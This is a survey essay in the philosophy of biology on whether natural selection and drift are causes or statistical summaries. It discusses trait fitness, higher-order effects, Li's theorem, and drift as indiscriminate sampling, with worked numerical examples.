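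Even if we can define trait fitness, it might not be a cause. Matthen and Ariew compare it to the expected return on an investment. Profits and dividends make an investment grow. The expected return is just that growth, estimated and projected forward, and it would be odd to count it as another cause. They allow that someone might call trait fitness a propensity, and therefore a cause, but they think this makes no difference to science, because explaining the propensity and explaining the growth would be the same task.

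The comparison works well for fitness as a statistic. The share of dark moths that disappeared from Majerus's garden can't have caused the disappearances, because nobody could calculate it until they had happened. But Cook and colleagues' estimate of a dark moth's chance of survival, relative to a pale one's, came with a margin of error, which makes sense only if there is a true value that the estimate might miss. Marshall Abrams distinguishes fitness as a statistic from the underlying quantity that biologists use it to estimate. According to Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Abrams holds that differences in the underlying fitness of types give selection its causal aspect.

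Abrams's distinction removes one reason for denying that trait fitness is causal. But a statisticalist could still accept that every moth has a real chance of surviving the day and say that the chance for dark moths as a group only summarizes those individual chances.

### Whose fitness matters

Sober defends causalism by giving trait fitness priority over the fitness of individual organisms. Unlike the statisticalists, he accepts that a trait's fitness equals the average fitness of its bearers, but he thinks evolutionary biologists have almost no use for the fitness of a particular organism. In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2019) points out that each organism lives only once, so estimating its fitness from that life is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. If we toss a thousand different coins once each, we still learn little about any of them, but we learn their average bias quite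 precisely, with a standard error of at most 0.016. Biologists can measure trait fitness because most traits that interest them have many bearers.

He doesn't even think that evolutionary theory requires us to call Scriven's twins equally fit. If lightning killed only one of them, the twins must have been in slightly different places, and perhaps one place was slightly more dangerous.

Sober, though, does not regard the fitness of a trait as a propensity. In 2013 he argued that it doesn't measure how much the trait helps its bearers. Suppose that all dark moths in a population have hairy feet and no pale moths do. Hairy feet and dark colour then have the same fitness, because the same moths have both, even if the hair is useless and the colour helps them survive. He does regard variation in trait fitness as a propensity. If dark moths leave three young on average and pale moths leave two,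 the population is disposed to become darker, but it isn't if both leave three. On this view the cause is a feature of the whole population, and we can't tell from the fitness of either trait alone which way the population will change.

*Is Organismic Fitness at the Basis of Evolutionary Theory?* (Pence and Ramsey, 2015) argues instead that the fitness of organisms underlies both the concept of fitness and its use as a measure of evolutionary change. Traits spread only because the organisms that have them reproduce. Sober's coins seem to support this view, since a thousand coins have an average bias only if each coin has a bias of its own. But Sober can accept that, since he says one could in principle discover an organism's fitness by cloning it many times and raising the clones in identical environments. The dispute is mostly about which notion is more useful, and a causalist could take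 either side.

Ramsey (2015) suggests that fitness is a structuring cause of evolution, using Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a button triggers a doorbell, and the wiring is a structuring cause because it makes the button ring a bell rather than turn on a light. Similarly, a hungry bird triggers the death of a moth, but the differences between the moths are the reason that hungry birds make the population darker.

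This helps answer anyone who thinks that fitness could be a cause only by giving moths an extra push. A statisticalist may say that camouflage does the structuring and that "fitness" is just a general word for camouflage, speed, resistance to disease and so on. Mayne would not regard this as an objection. He calls fitness causal precisely because changing the physical properties it depends on would change the probabilities of reproductive outcomes. It is hard to see what remains in dispute about the fitness of organisms. The dispute over trait fitness remains, because the mixed population above contains the same differences in fitness between organisms, yet its mix of colours does not change.

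Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg want to explain fitness without appealing to propensities or populations. In *Fitness, Probability and the Principles of Natural Selection* (2017, a reprint of their 2004 paper), they argue that the view that natural selection is exclusively about populations rests on an analysis of fitness as a propensity that nobody can substantiate. They compare organisms two at a time. One wolf is fitter than another if its traits better solve the problems their environment poses, such as catching deer. Bouchard and Rosenberg think we need such comparisons to tell selection from drift, because the fitter wolf may still have fewer young through bad luck.

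If Bouchard and Rosenberg are right, selection is a causal relation between individuals, and the statisticalists were mistaken to look for it in population models. But different advantages have no common unit, so a faster wolf is hard to compare with one that resists disease better. The obvious solution is to measure how much each advantage adds to a wolf's expected reproduction, which brings back the probabilities that Bouchard and Rosenberg wanted to avoid.

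### Defining selection without fitness

One can also define selection without mentioning fitness. Jeler calls a definition trait-centred if it requires only that differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success. Millstein, for example, defines selection as a sampling process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to differences in their reproductive success. Fitness-centred definitions, such as Brandon's, require a difference in organisms' overall ability to survive and reproduce, which combines the effects of all their traits.

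The two kinds of definition have different implications for an example that Sober gave in 1984. Type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators. Suppose that, of 100 As and 100 Bs, disease kills 30 As and 10 Bs, while predators kill 10 As and 30 Bs. Sixty of each type survive, and the survivors are equally fertile. Since the types are equally fit overall, a fitness-centred definition implies that there is no selection between them. Sober thought it obvious that there was "a good deal of selecting going on", with disease favouring B and predators favouring A. A trait-centred definition implies that he was right, because resistance to disease is one of the causes of survival in this population, even though resistance to predators cancels its effect on the totals.

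Jeler thinks this is a good reason to prefer trait-centred definitions, but he also finds cases that they cannot handle unless amended. A single trait can have opposite effects in different organisms. Large size might raise a male's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 60%, because large males take the best shelters, and lower a female's from 50% to 40%, because large females starve more easily. If there are equal numbers of each sex, large and small animals survive equally often, so size has no overall effect on survival. Jeler therefore requires only that the trait be a contributing cause, one that affects reproductive success by some route even if its effects by other routes cancel this out.

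Some philosophers go further and give fitness no explanatory role. Mayne counts Peter Godfrey-Smith and Jun Otsuka among them. Godfrey-Smith appeals to how differences in traits actually contributed to reproduction, not to propensities. Otsuka treats fitness as purely descriptive and bases explanations on a population's causal structure. Neither of their accounts of selection depends on whether trait fitness is primitive, so both can ignore that question.

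But a causalist who adopts this trait-centred definition may be defending something that statisticalists never denied. If disease kills more As than Bs because the As lack resistance, that is Darwinian selection, but the dispute is about selection in population models, which Walsh and colleagues define by variation in trait fitness. In Sober's example, A and B have equal fitness, so a model of the two types predicts no change in their shares, however many animals die of disease. The trait-centred definition therefore does nothing to resolve the dispute about cases where the shares do change.

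## Selection as a statistical effect of births and deaths

Statisticalists hold that selection is the combined result of many births and deaths, counted by type, rather than a cause. They argue for this largely through analogies with physics, investment and games of chance. They also have to show how a theory about selection, so understood, can explain anything.

### Feathers, coins and pennies

Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, compare two experiments. In the first, someone drops a feather from a height of one metre. A prediction based on gravity alone usually gets the landing spot wrong because moving air pushes the feather aside. Any error comes from forces that the prediction left out. In the second, someone draws ten coins at random from a thousand, of which 500 lie heads up and 500 tails up. The most likely result is five of each, which happens about a quarter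 of the time. This prediction is based on the proportion of heads and tails among the thousand coins, not on any force, and a draw of seven heads and three tails does not indicate a neglected force. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew think population models resemble the theory of the coins, with selection corresponding to the expected result and drift to the departure from it.

A causalist could object that forces move coins too, and that a full account of how the person's fingers moved would explain the draw. Deulofeu Batllori replies that such an account would not explain why we should expect five heads, or why tossing ten fair coins gives eight heads 4.4% of the time while tossing a hundred gives eighty heads about once in 2.4 billion attempts. This is true, but it applies equally to feathers, since someone who drops a thousand feathers and asks why they scatter as they do also wants a statistical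 answer. Forces move the objects in both experiments, so the contrast seems to lie in the questions we ask about them.

The coins are also a better model of drift than of selection, because the drawer is no more likely to pick a coin that lies heads up. Biased pennies are a closer model of selection. Ten pennies lie on a table, five heads up and five tails up, and each has a 60% chance of landing heads up when tossed. Someone strikes the table hard enough to make them all jump. The expected ratio of heads to tails goes from 5:5 to 6:4, but no sorting force has acted on the set of pennies. The blow moved each penny, each fell according to its own bias, and the new ratio just summarizes how they landed. About 17% of the time there will be fewer heads than before, much as a fitter type sometimes becomes rarer through drift.

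But a causalist doesn't need a sorting force. If the pennies had been fair, the expected ratio would have stayed at 5:5, so their bias made a difference to the result. The statisticalist can reply that the bias belongs to each penny separately. But the pennies are all alike, whereas selection requires a difference between types, which no single moth has. The pennies also don't inherit anything. A second blow would leave the expected ratio at 6:4, while a type with a constant advantage keeps spreading because each generation starts from the frequency the last one reached.

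*Natural Selection as a Cause* objects to such analogies more generally, arguing that selection does not depend on chance or unknown factors the way games of chance do. For example, a bird hunting peppered moths on sooty bark takes more of the ones it can see, so it is not drawing moths at random.

### Higher-order effects

Games of chance are not essential to the statisticalist case. Walsh and colleagues rely more on the idea of a higher-order effect, a change in a whole system that results from causes acting separately on its parts. Their main example is the centre of mass of two particles. If the particles have masses m₁ and m₂ and positions x₁ and x₂ along a line, their centre of mass is at

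c = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

Suppose the particles have equal mass and move apart from the same point, one to the left and one to the right, each at one metre per second. The centre of mass stays at the starting point. After five seconds the left-hand particle hits a wall and bounces back. One second later it is four metres to the left of the start, the other particle is six metres to the right, and the centre of mass has moved one metre to the right.

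Neither particle sent a signal to the centre of mass. Walsh and colleagues point out that a signal would have had to travel faster than light, because the centre of mass starts to move at the instant of the collision. (They say that its location changes at that instant, which isn't strictly correct, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Whatever moved the particles is the only cause involved, and the new location of the centre of mass follows by arithmetic.

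Statisticalists regard changes in trait frequency in the same way. Leaving aside mutation and the like, trait frequencies change as organisms enter a population by birth or immigration and leave it by death or emigration. If pale organisms leave in disproportionate numbers, the dark form's share rises without anything having to act on the share itself.

Causalists can accept all of this, since they don't regard selection as an additional event. They say that variation in fitness exists before the births and deaths and affects which ones occur. The centre of mass of a set of particles follows arithmetically from their positions at the same moment, but next year's share of dark moths doesn't follow in that way from the camouflage of this year's moths, because the pale ones may be lucky.

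Walsh and colleagues accept that a property of a whole system can be a cause, as when the pressure of a gas bursts a balloon, even though the molecules do all the pushing. They count this as causation because the motions of the molecules do not logically entail that the balloon bursts. Variation in fitness does not logically entail a later change in frequency either, so causalists can argue that it is a cause in the same way. Statisticalists who reject this must say that trait fitness, unlike pressure, is not a real feature of the population. Their argument then depends on the weakly supported claim that trait fitness is primitive.

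### Diffusion and boiling water

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger gave another example. A drop of potassium permanganate in a glass of water starts as a dark purple patch and spreads until all the water is pale pink. Each molecule moves at random and is as likely to go one way as the other. Schrödinger imagined a thin membrane across the water and asked how many molecules would reach it from each side. Suppose there are 800 molecules on the left and 200 on the right, and that a tenth of those on each side cross in a second. Then 80 go right and 20 go left, which leaves 740 and 260. In the next second 74 go right and 26 go left. This continues until there are about 500 on each side, after which roughly 50 cross each way every second and the numbers hardly change.

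Walsh and colleagues conclude that there is no diffusive force, since causes act only on individual molecules. They also conclude that we can explain the spreading by how these causes are distributed, without listing what happened to each molecule. More molecules are moving away from the crowded side than towards it because more of them are there.

Both conclusions seem right, but the absence of a diffusive force doesn't show that the difference in concentration is not a cause. A chemist would normally say that a larger difference makes the substance spread faster, without meaning that anything pushes the molecules apart. Diffusion also lacks the most important feature of selection, because molecules on both sides have the same chance of crossing, whereas the dark and pale moths have different chances of surviving.

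Matthen and Ariew give a different reason for denying that selection is a causal process. They compare selection to the flow of heat through a pot of water on a stove. Up close, the flow is jerky, and in places energy passes from cooler water to warmer. Overall, heat flows in only one direction, since reversing the conditions will not make it flow from the boiling water back into the stove. They hold that fundamental physical processes are continuous and reversible, so the flow of heat is not one of them. They call it a trend, meaning a change over time in those properties of a collection that follow mathematically from the properties of its members. Field biologists can observe reversals in selection too, and Matthen and Ariew conclude that selection is also a trend.

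This standard rules out too much. A bird eating a moth is an irreversible process, in part because digestion gives off heat. If a process has to be reversible to count as causal, then predation is not causal, but statisticalists need predation and other causes of death to be real causes. Matthen and Ariew do restrict their conclusion to fundamental processes, and they allow that trait fitnesses predict trends and "may thus be considered probabilistic causes". That is a large concession, because few causalists think that selection is a cause in the sense that a collision between two particles is, and many would be content to call it a probabilistic cause.

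### Li's theorem and the two funds

Matthen and Ariew also use a theorem from the geneticist C. C. Li to state what selection is in general. In any population whose parts grow at different rates, the growth rate of the whole rises at a speed proportional to the variance in those rates. They illustrate this with an investor who puts $100 into fund A, which grows by 6% a year, and $100 into fund B, which grows by 2%.

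| | Fund A | Fund B | A's share of the money | Average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100.00 | $100.00 | 50.0% | 4.00% |
| After 1 year | $106.00 | $102.00 | 51.0% | 4.04% |
| After 40 years | $1,028.57 | $220.80 | 82.3% | 5.29% |

(The balances given for year 40, $970 and $216, are those for year 39.) Neither fund's growth rate rises. The average growth rate rises because a growing share of the money is in the faster fund, and it approaches 6% without reaching it.

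To see why the variance matters, let sᵢ be the share of the total in fund i, rᵢ that fund's growth rate and r̄ the average rate. If growth is continuous, each share changes at the rate sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so a fund gains share when it beats the average. The average rate therefore changes at the rate

Σ sᵢ·rᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄) = Σ sᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)².

The two sides are equal because the shares' gains and losses cancel, so subtracting r̄ from the first rᵢ doesn't change the sum. The right-hand side is the variance in growth rates. With yearly growth, the average rises each year by the variance divided by 1 + r̄. At the start this is 0.0004 / 1.04, or about 0.00038, which takes the average from 4% to 4.04%. By year 40 most of the money is in one fund, so the variance has fallen to 0.00023 and the average rises by only 0.02 percentage points a year.

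On this account, selection is what happens to the parts of a population when they grow at different rates. The investor never moved money from B to A, and the theorem holds whether profits, dividends or anything else makes a fund grow. It holds just as well for bacteria or moth lineages. Matthen and Ariew build more specific theories by adding conditions to it, such as sexual reproduction or Mendelian inheritance. These conditions define narrower kinds of selection, as "combination lock" defines a narrower kind of lock, and do not represent extra forces. To explain why the sickle-cell version of the haemoglobin gene persists, one compares what is probable under actual conditions with what would be probable without malaria, or without sexual reproduction.

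The theorem is very general, but that doesn't show that growth rates are not causes. Newton's F = ma applies equally to gravity, magnetism and a shove, and it still relates a cause to its effect. The example also leaves out chance. The funds grow at exactly 6% and 2%, so their expected and actual growth rates are the same, whereas in a real population the two differ. If the theorem is about actual growth rates, the change in shares follows by arithmetic, but then a type that spreads through luck alone counts as selected, and biologists want to call that drift. Reading the theorem as being about expected growth rates avoids this problem, but then the actual change no longer follows by arithmetic.

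### Two kinds of selection

The 2017 restatement by Walsh and colleagues tries to remove misunderstandings by limiting what statisticalism is about. Behind its claims that population models are explanatory, statistical and silent about causes, they identify four commitments:

1. Selection is a higher-order effect of what happens to individual organisms.
2. The concept of trait fitness is primitive.
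3. Population models are substrate neutral, meaning that they apply to anything whose types grow at different rates, whatever it is made of.
4. Whether a population is undergoing selection or drift depends on the model that someone uses to describe it.

These commitments concern what they call Modern Synthesis selection, which is change in the mix of traits when trait fitnesses vary. The name refers to the theory that combined Darwin's ideas with Mendelian genetics in the first half of the twentieth century. Statisticalism makes no claim about Darwinian selection, which they define as change in the mix of lineages when individual organisms differ in their propensities to survive and reproduce.

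The division has some historical support. In a 1952 address to the Royal Statistical Society, Fisher complained that Darwin had not realized the argument for natural selection is "manifestly statistical". Ariew, in *How Statistics Changed Natural Selection*, replies that Darwin knew and used the statistical methods of his day but considered adaptation an ecological matter. Ariew thinks the Modern Synthesis replaced Darwin's theory with one of a different kind. Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015), in *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, even say that Sober's theory of forces adequately describes Darwin's theory, though not the modern one.

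Deulofeu Batllori suggests that distinguishing the two kinds of selection could turn the dispute into a verbal one, with each side right about the kind it has in mind. Part of the dispute does look verbal. Walsh and colleagues define Modern Synthesis selection as a change in the distribution of traits, and a change can't cause itself. Causalists such as Millstein and Stephens distinguish selection as a process from selection as its product, and they claim only that the process is a cause.

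The two sides still disagree about what a population model describes. Causalists agree that such models leave out the ecological causes of differences in fitness. But the models may still include the causes of changes in frequency, because the differences in fitness may themselves be those causes. Similarly, a doctor can explain a patient's thirst by a high fever without knowing which infection caused the fever.

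When Sober pointed out that many causalists accept some of the four commitments, Walsh and colleagues agreed but replied that only statisticalism is consistent with all four. A causalist can easily accept the third, for the reason that F = ma suggests, and can just as easily accept the first if it means only that every change in frequency consists of things that happen to individuals. Huneman (2011), in *Natural Selection: A Case for the Counterfactual Approach*, accepts about that much. He grants that statisticalists have shown that selection is not a cause added to the interactions between organisms, but he still counts it as causal because, on his account, selection consists in traits and gene versions making a difference to how their frequencies change. The second and fourth commitments therefore separate the two sides, and a statisticalist cannot defend either of them just by pointing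 out that populations are made of organisms.

### Explaining without citing causes

The statisticalist view also requires that a change can be explained without citing its causes. Ariew and colleagues separate this from the claim that selection is not a cause. They argue that even if some population-level process deserves the name "selection", population models might explain a change without referring to it.

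Some explanations do seem to work like this. Suppose 1,000 students take a ten-question true-or-false test in a language that none of them knows. About 55 will get two or fewer answers right. If those 55 take another such test, they will average about five right answers, even if they have learned nothing in between. Their first scores were low because of bad luck, and they are unlikely to be as unlucky again as a group. The philosopher Marc Lange, whose work Deulofeu Batllori discusses, calls such explanations "really statistical". They depend only on a process involving chance, and Lange thinks that explanations by drift are of this kind.

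Ariew and colleagues take their main example from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are usually closer to the average than their parents are. The spread of heights still stays about the same from one generation to the next, because children of the same parent differ in height. Suppose that heights follow a normal curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and that a parent's children are, on average, half as far from the mean as the parent. The expected heights of different parents' children then have a standard deviation of only 3.5 cm. If children of the same parent also vary around their expected height with a standard deviation of about 6.1 cm, the total variance is 3.5² + 6.1², or about 49, the same as in the parents' generation (7²).

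A normal curve of heights in one generation does not entail the same curve in later ones. Under blending inheritance, heights could stay normally distributed while the curve narrowed each generation. Ariew and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that this entailment let Galton do without causes. Galton's calculation works only because children of the same parent vary by the right amount to keep the curve's width constant, which depends on how inheritance works. Statisticalists can call this a statistical fact about transmission, but it is also a fact about what parents' bodies do.

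Their other example is a gas. If a mole of gas doubles in volume at a constant temperature, its pressure halves. Nobody could trace the paths of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, and doing so wouldn't show that the pressure would have halved for almost any other set of paths. Ariew and colleagues take this point from the philosopher James Woodward and conclude that the explanation cites no causes. But Woodward's test, which they quote, is that an explanation is causal if it shows how one thing would change under an intervention on another. Pulling out a piston lowers the pressure, so the explanation is causal by this test even though it omits the molecules' paths. By the same test, a population model would give a causal explanation if changing the variation in fitness affected the trait frequencies.

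Another worry is that deducing a result is not the same as explaining it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Ariew and colleagues answer that a statistical explanation also lets us work out how the result would have differed if the population's statistical properties had been different. This helps, but probably not enough, because we can also use the shadow to calculate how tall the pole would have been if the shadow had been longer. The usual reason for saying that the pole explains the shadow, rather than the reverse, is that the pole causes the shadow. A statisticalist needs another reason for saying that trait fitnesses explain changes in frequency and not the other way round.

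The example of the students' test scores still makes it plausible that some explanations are not causal, and population models may sometimes provide such explanations, particularly of drift. But as Deulofeu Batllori says, this would not prove that selection is not a cause, although he thinks it supports that conclusion. The law of large numbers might explain why about 300 houses burn down in a region every year, and each fire would still have had a cause.

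### Changing the mix and changing the members

Walsh and colleagues find an early version of their view in Lewontin's distinction between transformational and variational explanations. In transformational change, a collection changes because its members do. A group of stars becomes redder, for example, if each star reddens with age. In variational change, the members stay the same but the proportions of different kinds change. Moths darkened as a group in this way because birds ate more of the pale ones. The change would have been transformational if soot had stained each moth.

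Selection works by changing the mix of organisms in a population, and Sober argued in 1984 that it therefore cannot explain why a particular organism has the traits it has. He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only children who read that well, but not why any one of them does. That depends on how the child learned to read. By the same reasoning, selection explains why most moths in a sooty wood are dark, but a given moth is dark because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

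The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection can also affect which organisms come into existence. Suppose an eye needs two mutations, and 10,000 animals are born in each generation. If 100 of them carry the first mutation, and the second occurs in one birth in 10,000, the chance that a generation includes an animal with both is about 1%. If selection has already spread the first mutation to the whole population, the chance is about 63%. Selection therefore helps explain how such an eye arose, as well as how common it became. Sober could still say that the first animal with both mutations got one from its parents and the other from a copying error. Neander seems to be explaining why there are any animals with such eyes, while Sober is explaining why this animal is one of them.

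The variational character of selection does not favour statisticalism. Sober, a causalist, holds that selection causes populations to change but does not explain the traits of their members. His classroom example shows that these claims are compatible. A school admits children to a room only if they read at a certain level. This rule does not teach any child to read, but the average reading level in the room would fall if the school dropped it.

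## Whether drift and selection are separate causes

Biologists often say that one trait spread by selection and another by drift, which makes selection and drift sound like rival causes. But "drift" can also mean just the difference between the outcome expected from the traits' fitnesses and the actual outcome. If dark moths should make up 14.3% of the next generation and they make up 13%, the shortfall of 1.3 percentage points is drift, whatever produced it. Because drift in this sense is the difference itself, it can't be the cause of that difference.

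In 1984, John Beatty described drift as a process. In every generation some organisms become parents and others don't, which Beatty called parent sampling. The sampling is discriminate if physical differences between organisms affect which of them reproduce, and indiscriminate if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates the distinction with an urn of coloured balls, which a blindfolded person samples indiscriminately and a person looking for a certain colour samples discriminately. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* discusses brown and yellow snails that live in a cow pasture, where the cows step on some of them regardless of colour.

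In 2002 Millstein restated the distinction in causal terms. She defined drift as a process in which heritable physical differences between organisms are causally irrelevant to differences in their reproductive success, and selection as one in which they are causally relevant. She also separated each process from its outcomes. For example, if cows crush snails regardless of color and happen to kill brown and yellow ones in proportion to their numbers, drift has occurred even though the proportion of each color has not changed.

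### Dark moths on pale trees

Beatty used the peppered moth to show how hard the distinction can be to apply. To put numbers on his case, suppose that a wood has ten dark moths and ten pale ones, that 60% of its trees are dark, and that moths settle on trees without regard to colour. Birds eat half of the moths on trees that don't match their colour and none of the others. On average, four dark moths settle on pale trees and birds eat two of them, while six pale moths settle on dark trees and birds eat three. That leaves eight dark moths and seven pale ones, so the dark form is fitter in this wood.

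One year, however, eight of the ten dark moths settle on pale trees, and birds eat four. The chance of at least eight settling there is only about 1.2%. The pale moths lose three, as usual. The dark form's share falls from 50% to 46% instead of rising to the expected 53%.

On Millstein's account, this is selection. Birds caught each moth because its colour made it visible, so colour was causally relevant, and the decline of the dark form is an improbable outcome of a selection process. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew would call it drift, because the result differs from what the fitnesses predict. One could also call it both, if different stages of the same year can count as different processes. The moths settled without regard to colour, which would be drift, and the birds then hunted by colour, which would be selection.

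Beatty concluded that selection and drift are conceptually hard to distinguish when selection has improbable results. *Beatty on Chance and Natural Selection* replies that his example shows at most that their effects are sometimes hard to separate. That seems right, because we know exactly what happened to these moths, and the three verdicts differ only in which facts the words "selection" and "drift" refer to.

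The process definition has other problems, though. Brandon (2005), in *The difference between selection and drift*, objects that it leaves the vast majority of real cases uncategorized. He thinks selection and drift are the same process, sampling, and that drift is any deviation from expected reproduction due to sampling error. Sober objects that the process definition doesn't mention population size and implies that a trait can't undergo selection and drift at the same time and place.

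The biologist Maxime Lamotte's work on land snails partly answers Sober's complaint. Lamotte studied over 900 populations of a snail whose shells vary in colour. He accepted that camouflage gave some colours an advantage, but he also thought that chance differences among the first snails to colonize a place had mattered a lot. On his account, both kinds of sampling had therefore affected the same trait. This reply works because the founding of a colony and the later hunting by birds are different events. But it doesn't cover luck within the hunting itself, such as which of the visible snails a bird happens to find.

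Jeler suggests that each side is right about a different kind of drift. When cows trample snails, the snails' locations cause differences in reproduction, and this process is separate from any selection for colour. But if colour merely gives each snail a certain chance of surviving, the process behind selection can by itself produce a result that departs from expectation. Whether this second kind of drift exists depends on whether such chances are real or just reflect details we have left out.

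### Lightning, poachers and ignorance

Alexander Rosenberg argued in his 1994 book *Instrumental Biology* that drift enters evolutionary theory only because we are ignorant of particular causes. In his example, poachers kill a disproportionate number of long-necked giraffes in a population where long necks are normally an advantage. A biologist who doesn't know about the poachers sees the fitter animals decline and calls the decline drift. Once she learns about the poachers, she can treat them as part of an environment in which long necks were briefly a disadvantage, and call the decline selection.

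Whether she should do so depends on why the poachers shot those giraffes. If long necks made the animals easier to spot, she has discovered selection. But the poachers may have camped near a herd that happened to include many long-necked animals and shot whichever came closest. Then even someone who knew everything about the shooting would find that neck length made no difference. So indiscriminate sampling is more than a name for our ignorance, although biologists may attribute a change to it out of ignorance.

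Matthen and Ariew think Rosenberg is right about attempts to reconstruct particular histories but wrong about evolutionary theory, which leaves out individual causes by design. They imagine two similar animals, one with better eyesight. In one scenario, the animal with poor eyesight falls off a cliff because it can't see well. In the other, lightning kills the animal with good eyesight. One might call the fall selection and the lightning strike drift.

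Matthen and Ariew think this confuses facts about large collections of events with facts about individual ones. Lightning doesn't favour good or bad eyesight in the long run, so it is not a factor in selection. A fatal strike still changes the population, as any death does. Under the theory, poor eyesight only makes an early death more probable, which already allows for deaths by lightning. They compare this to tossing a fair coin four times. Exactly two heads are six times as likely as four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing it explain both results, so chance is not an extra cause that is present only when four heads come up.

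This is a good argument against the idea that drift pushes populations off their expected course. But the two deaths still differ, because eyesight caused the fall and had nothing to do with the lightning strike. Matthen and Ariew allow that someone might sort every event in a population's history this way, which is all that Millstein's distinction requires.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a statisticalist could adopt her distinction, defining drift as indiscriminate sampling, and still think that the resulting change is just the sum of what happened to individuals. But statisticalists have to make sense of biologists' claims that something happened because of drift and not selection. Matthen tries to do this in *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* without treating drift as a cause.

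Someone sympathetic to Rosenberg might say that if physics determines every death, there are no real chances of survival. Pence, in *The conflation of “chance” in evolution*, responds by imagining a coin-flipping machine in a deterministic universe. The range of speeds and spins it gives the coins makes the probability of heads one half, whether or not anyone calculates it. Pence regards the machine as a probabilistic cause of the results.

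This answers the charge that the probabilities only measure ignorance. But it may not trouble statisticalists, since Pence also says that such probabilities "just are a way of summarizing the micro-level physical facts". Pierrick Bourrat, who is more demanding, accepts that selection and drift are population-level causes when they rely on genuinely indeterministic events, and in some cases where a trait's fitness depends on how common it is.

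### The effect of population size

Suppose that two versions of a gene, A and a, each make up half of the copies in a population, and that the copies in the next generation are a random sample. If p is the expected share of A and n is the number of copies drawn, the standard deviation of A's actual share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 20 copies, the spread is √(0.25 / 20), or 11.2 percentage points. With a hundred times as many copies, 2,000, it is a tenth as large, or 1.1 points. The table compares these cases with ones in which A has a 10% advantage, which raises its expected share to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or 52.4%.

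| Copies drawn | Advantage of A | Expected share of A | Standard deviation | Chance that A becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 50.0% | 11.2 points | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 52.4% | 11.2 points | 33% |
| 2,000 | none | 50.0% | 1.1 points | 49% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 52.4% | 1.1 points | 2% |

With 20 copies, the fitter version becomes rarer a third of the time, but with 2,000 it hardly ever does. Many causalists conclude that population size makes a causal difference, and biologists have varied it in experiments on fruit flies. A statisticalist can reply that the table just illustrates the law of large numbers, which applies equally to coin tosses and doesn't cause anything.

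These calculations use the Wright–Fisher model, in which every copy in the new generation is a separate random draw. Clatterbuck, in *Drift beyond Wright–Fisher*, argues that the debate's focus on this model has made the statisticalists' arguments more plausible. Other models make different predictions. Some marine animals, for example, produce so many eggs that a few parents can supply much of the next generation. If 2,000 copies descend from only 20 randomly drawn ones, each copied 100 times, the standard deviation is 11.2 points again. The spread therefore depends on how organisms reproduce as well as on how many there are. A statisticalist can still call the spread sampling error, but its size has causes that biologists can study.

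Drift's dependence on population size also helps biologists detect it. If drift is important, small isolated populations should differ from one another more than large ones do. The biologist Arthur Cain had complained that claims about drift rested only on a failure to find selection. Millstein argues that Lamotte answered this complaint by describing a pattern that only drift would produce and showing that his snails fitted it. This is further evidence against Rosenberg, because ignorance of the causes would give us no reason to expect any particular pattern.

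### Eighty per cent selection, twenty per cent drift

Matthen and Ariew think it is incoherent to ask how much selection and drift each contributed to a change, though the question seems natural if both did contribute. In a reply to Bouchard and Rosenberg, they reject the idea that selection could have contributed 80% to the evolution of the human eye and drift 20%.

Subtracting the expected change from the actual change measures how far the result was from the expectation, but it doesn't measure how much of the change selection and drift were each responsible for. Suppose that A, with its 10% advantage, goes from 10 copies out of 20 to 12. Its share rises by ten percentage points, of which 2.4 were expected from the fitnesses. If we attribute the expected part to selection and the rest to drift, selection is responsible for 24% of the change and drift for 76%. But if A falls to nine copies,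 the same method makes selection responsible for −48% of the change and drift for 148%. If A stays at ten copies, there is no change to divide.

Matthen and Ariew think we can quantify the role of chance only for types of events. We can say, for example, that a new trait such as human hairlessness is more likely to take hold in a small population, but they think it makes no sense to ask how much chance contributed to the actual history of human hairlessness. They write that a claim that drift was involved to a particular degree in such a history "generally has no determinate truth value".

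Sober, whose theory of forces they were attacking, had already rejected dividing a result into such shares in 1984. If a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, he said, nobody can say how much of the result is due to the coin's fairness and how much to the number of tosses. In 2013, he, Hayley Clatterbuck and Richard Lewontin argued that it makes no sense to ask whether drift dominates selection for a single gene version in a single population. Biologists often say that drift dominates when the product Ns is much smaller than some threshold, such as one half, where N is the effective population size and s measures the advantage in fitness. The effective population size is the number of organisms adjusted for complications such as an unequal sex ratio.

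Their reason differs from Matthen and Ariew's. They treat selection and drift as causes that act on populations, but argue that there is still no fact about which is stronger. The table above makes this plausible, because it is hard to see how to compare a change in the average with a change in the spread. Removing A's advantage lowers its expected share by 2.4 points and hardly changes the standard deviation. Increasing the number of copies from 20 to 2,000 lowers the standard deviation by ten points and does not change the expected share.

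Smoking and asbestos raise a similar problem. Both cause lung cancer, but which looks stronger depends on how many cigarettes we compare with how many grams of asbestos. Even a common unit may not help. Schooling and revision both affect a test score, and both can be measured in time, but comparing an extra half-hour of each wouldn't tell us which is the stronger cause.

The product Ns can also mislead. A new advantageous gene version can have a better chance of taking over when Ns is lower, even if drift then dominates. Suppose a single new copy has an advantage of s = 0.001. In a population with N = 1,000, Ns is 1 and the copy has about a 0.2% chance of eventually taking over. With N = 100, Ns is only 0.1, but the chance is about 0.6%, because a single copy is a larger share of a smaller population.

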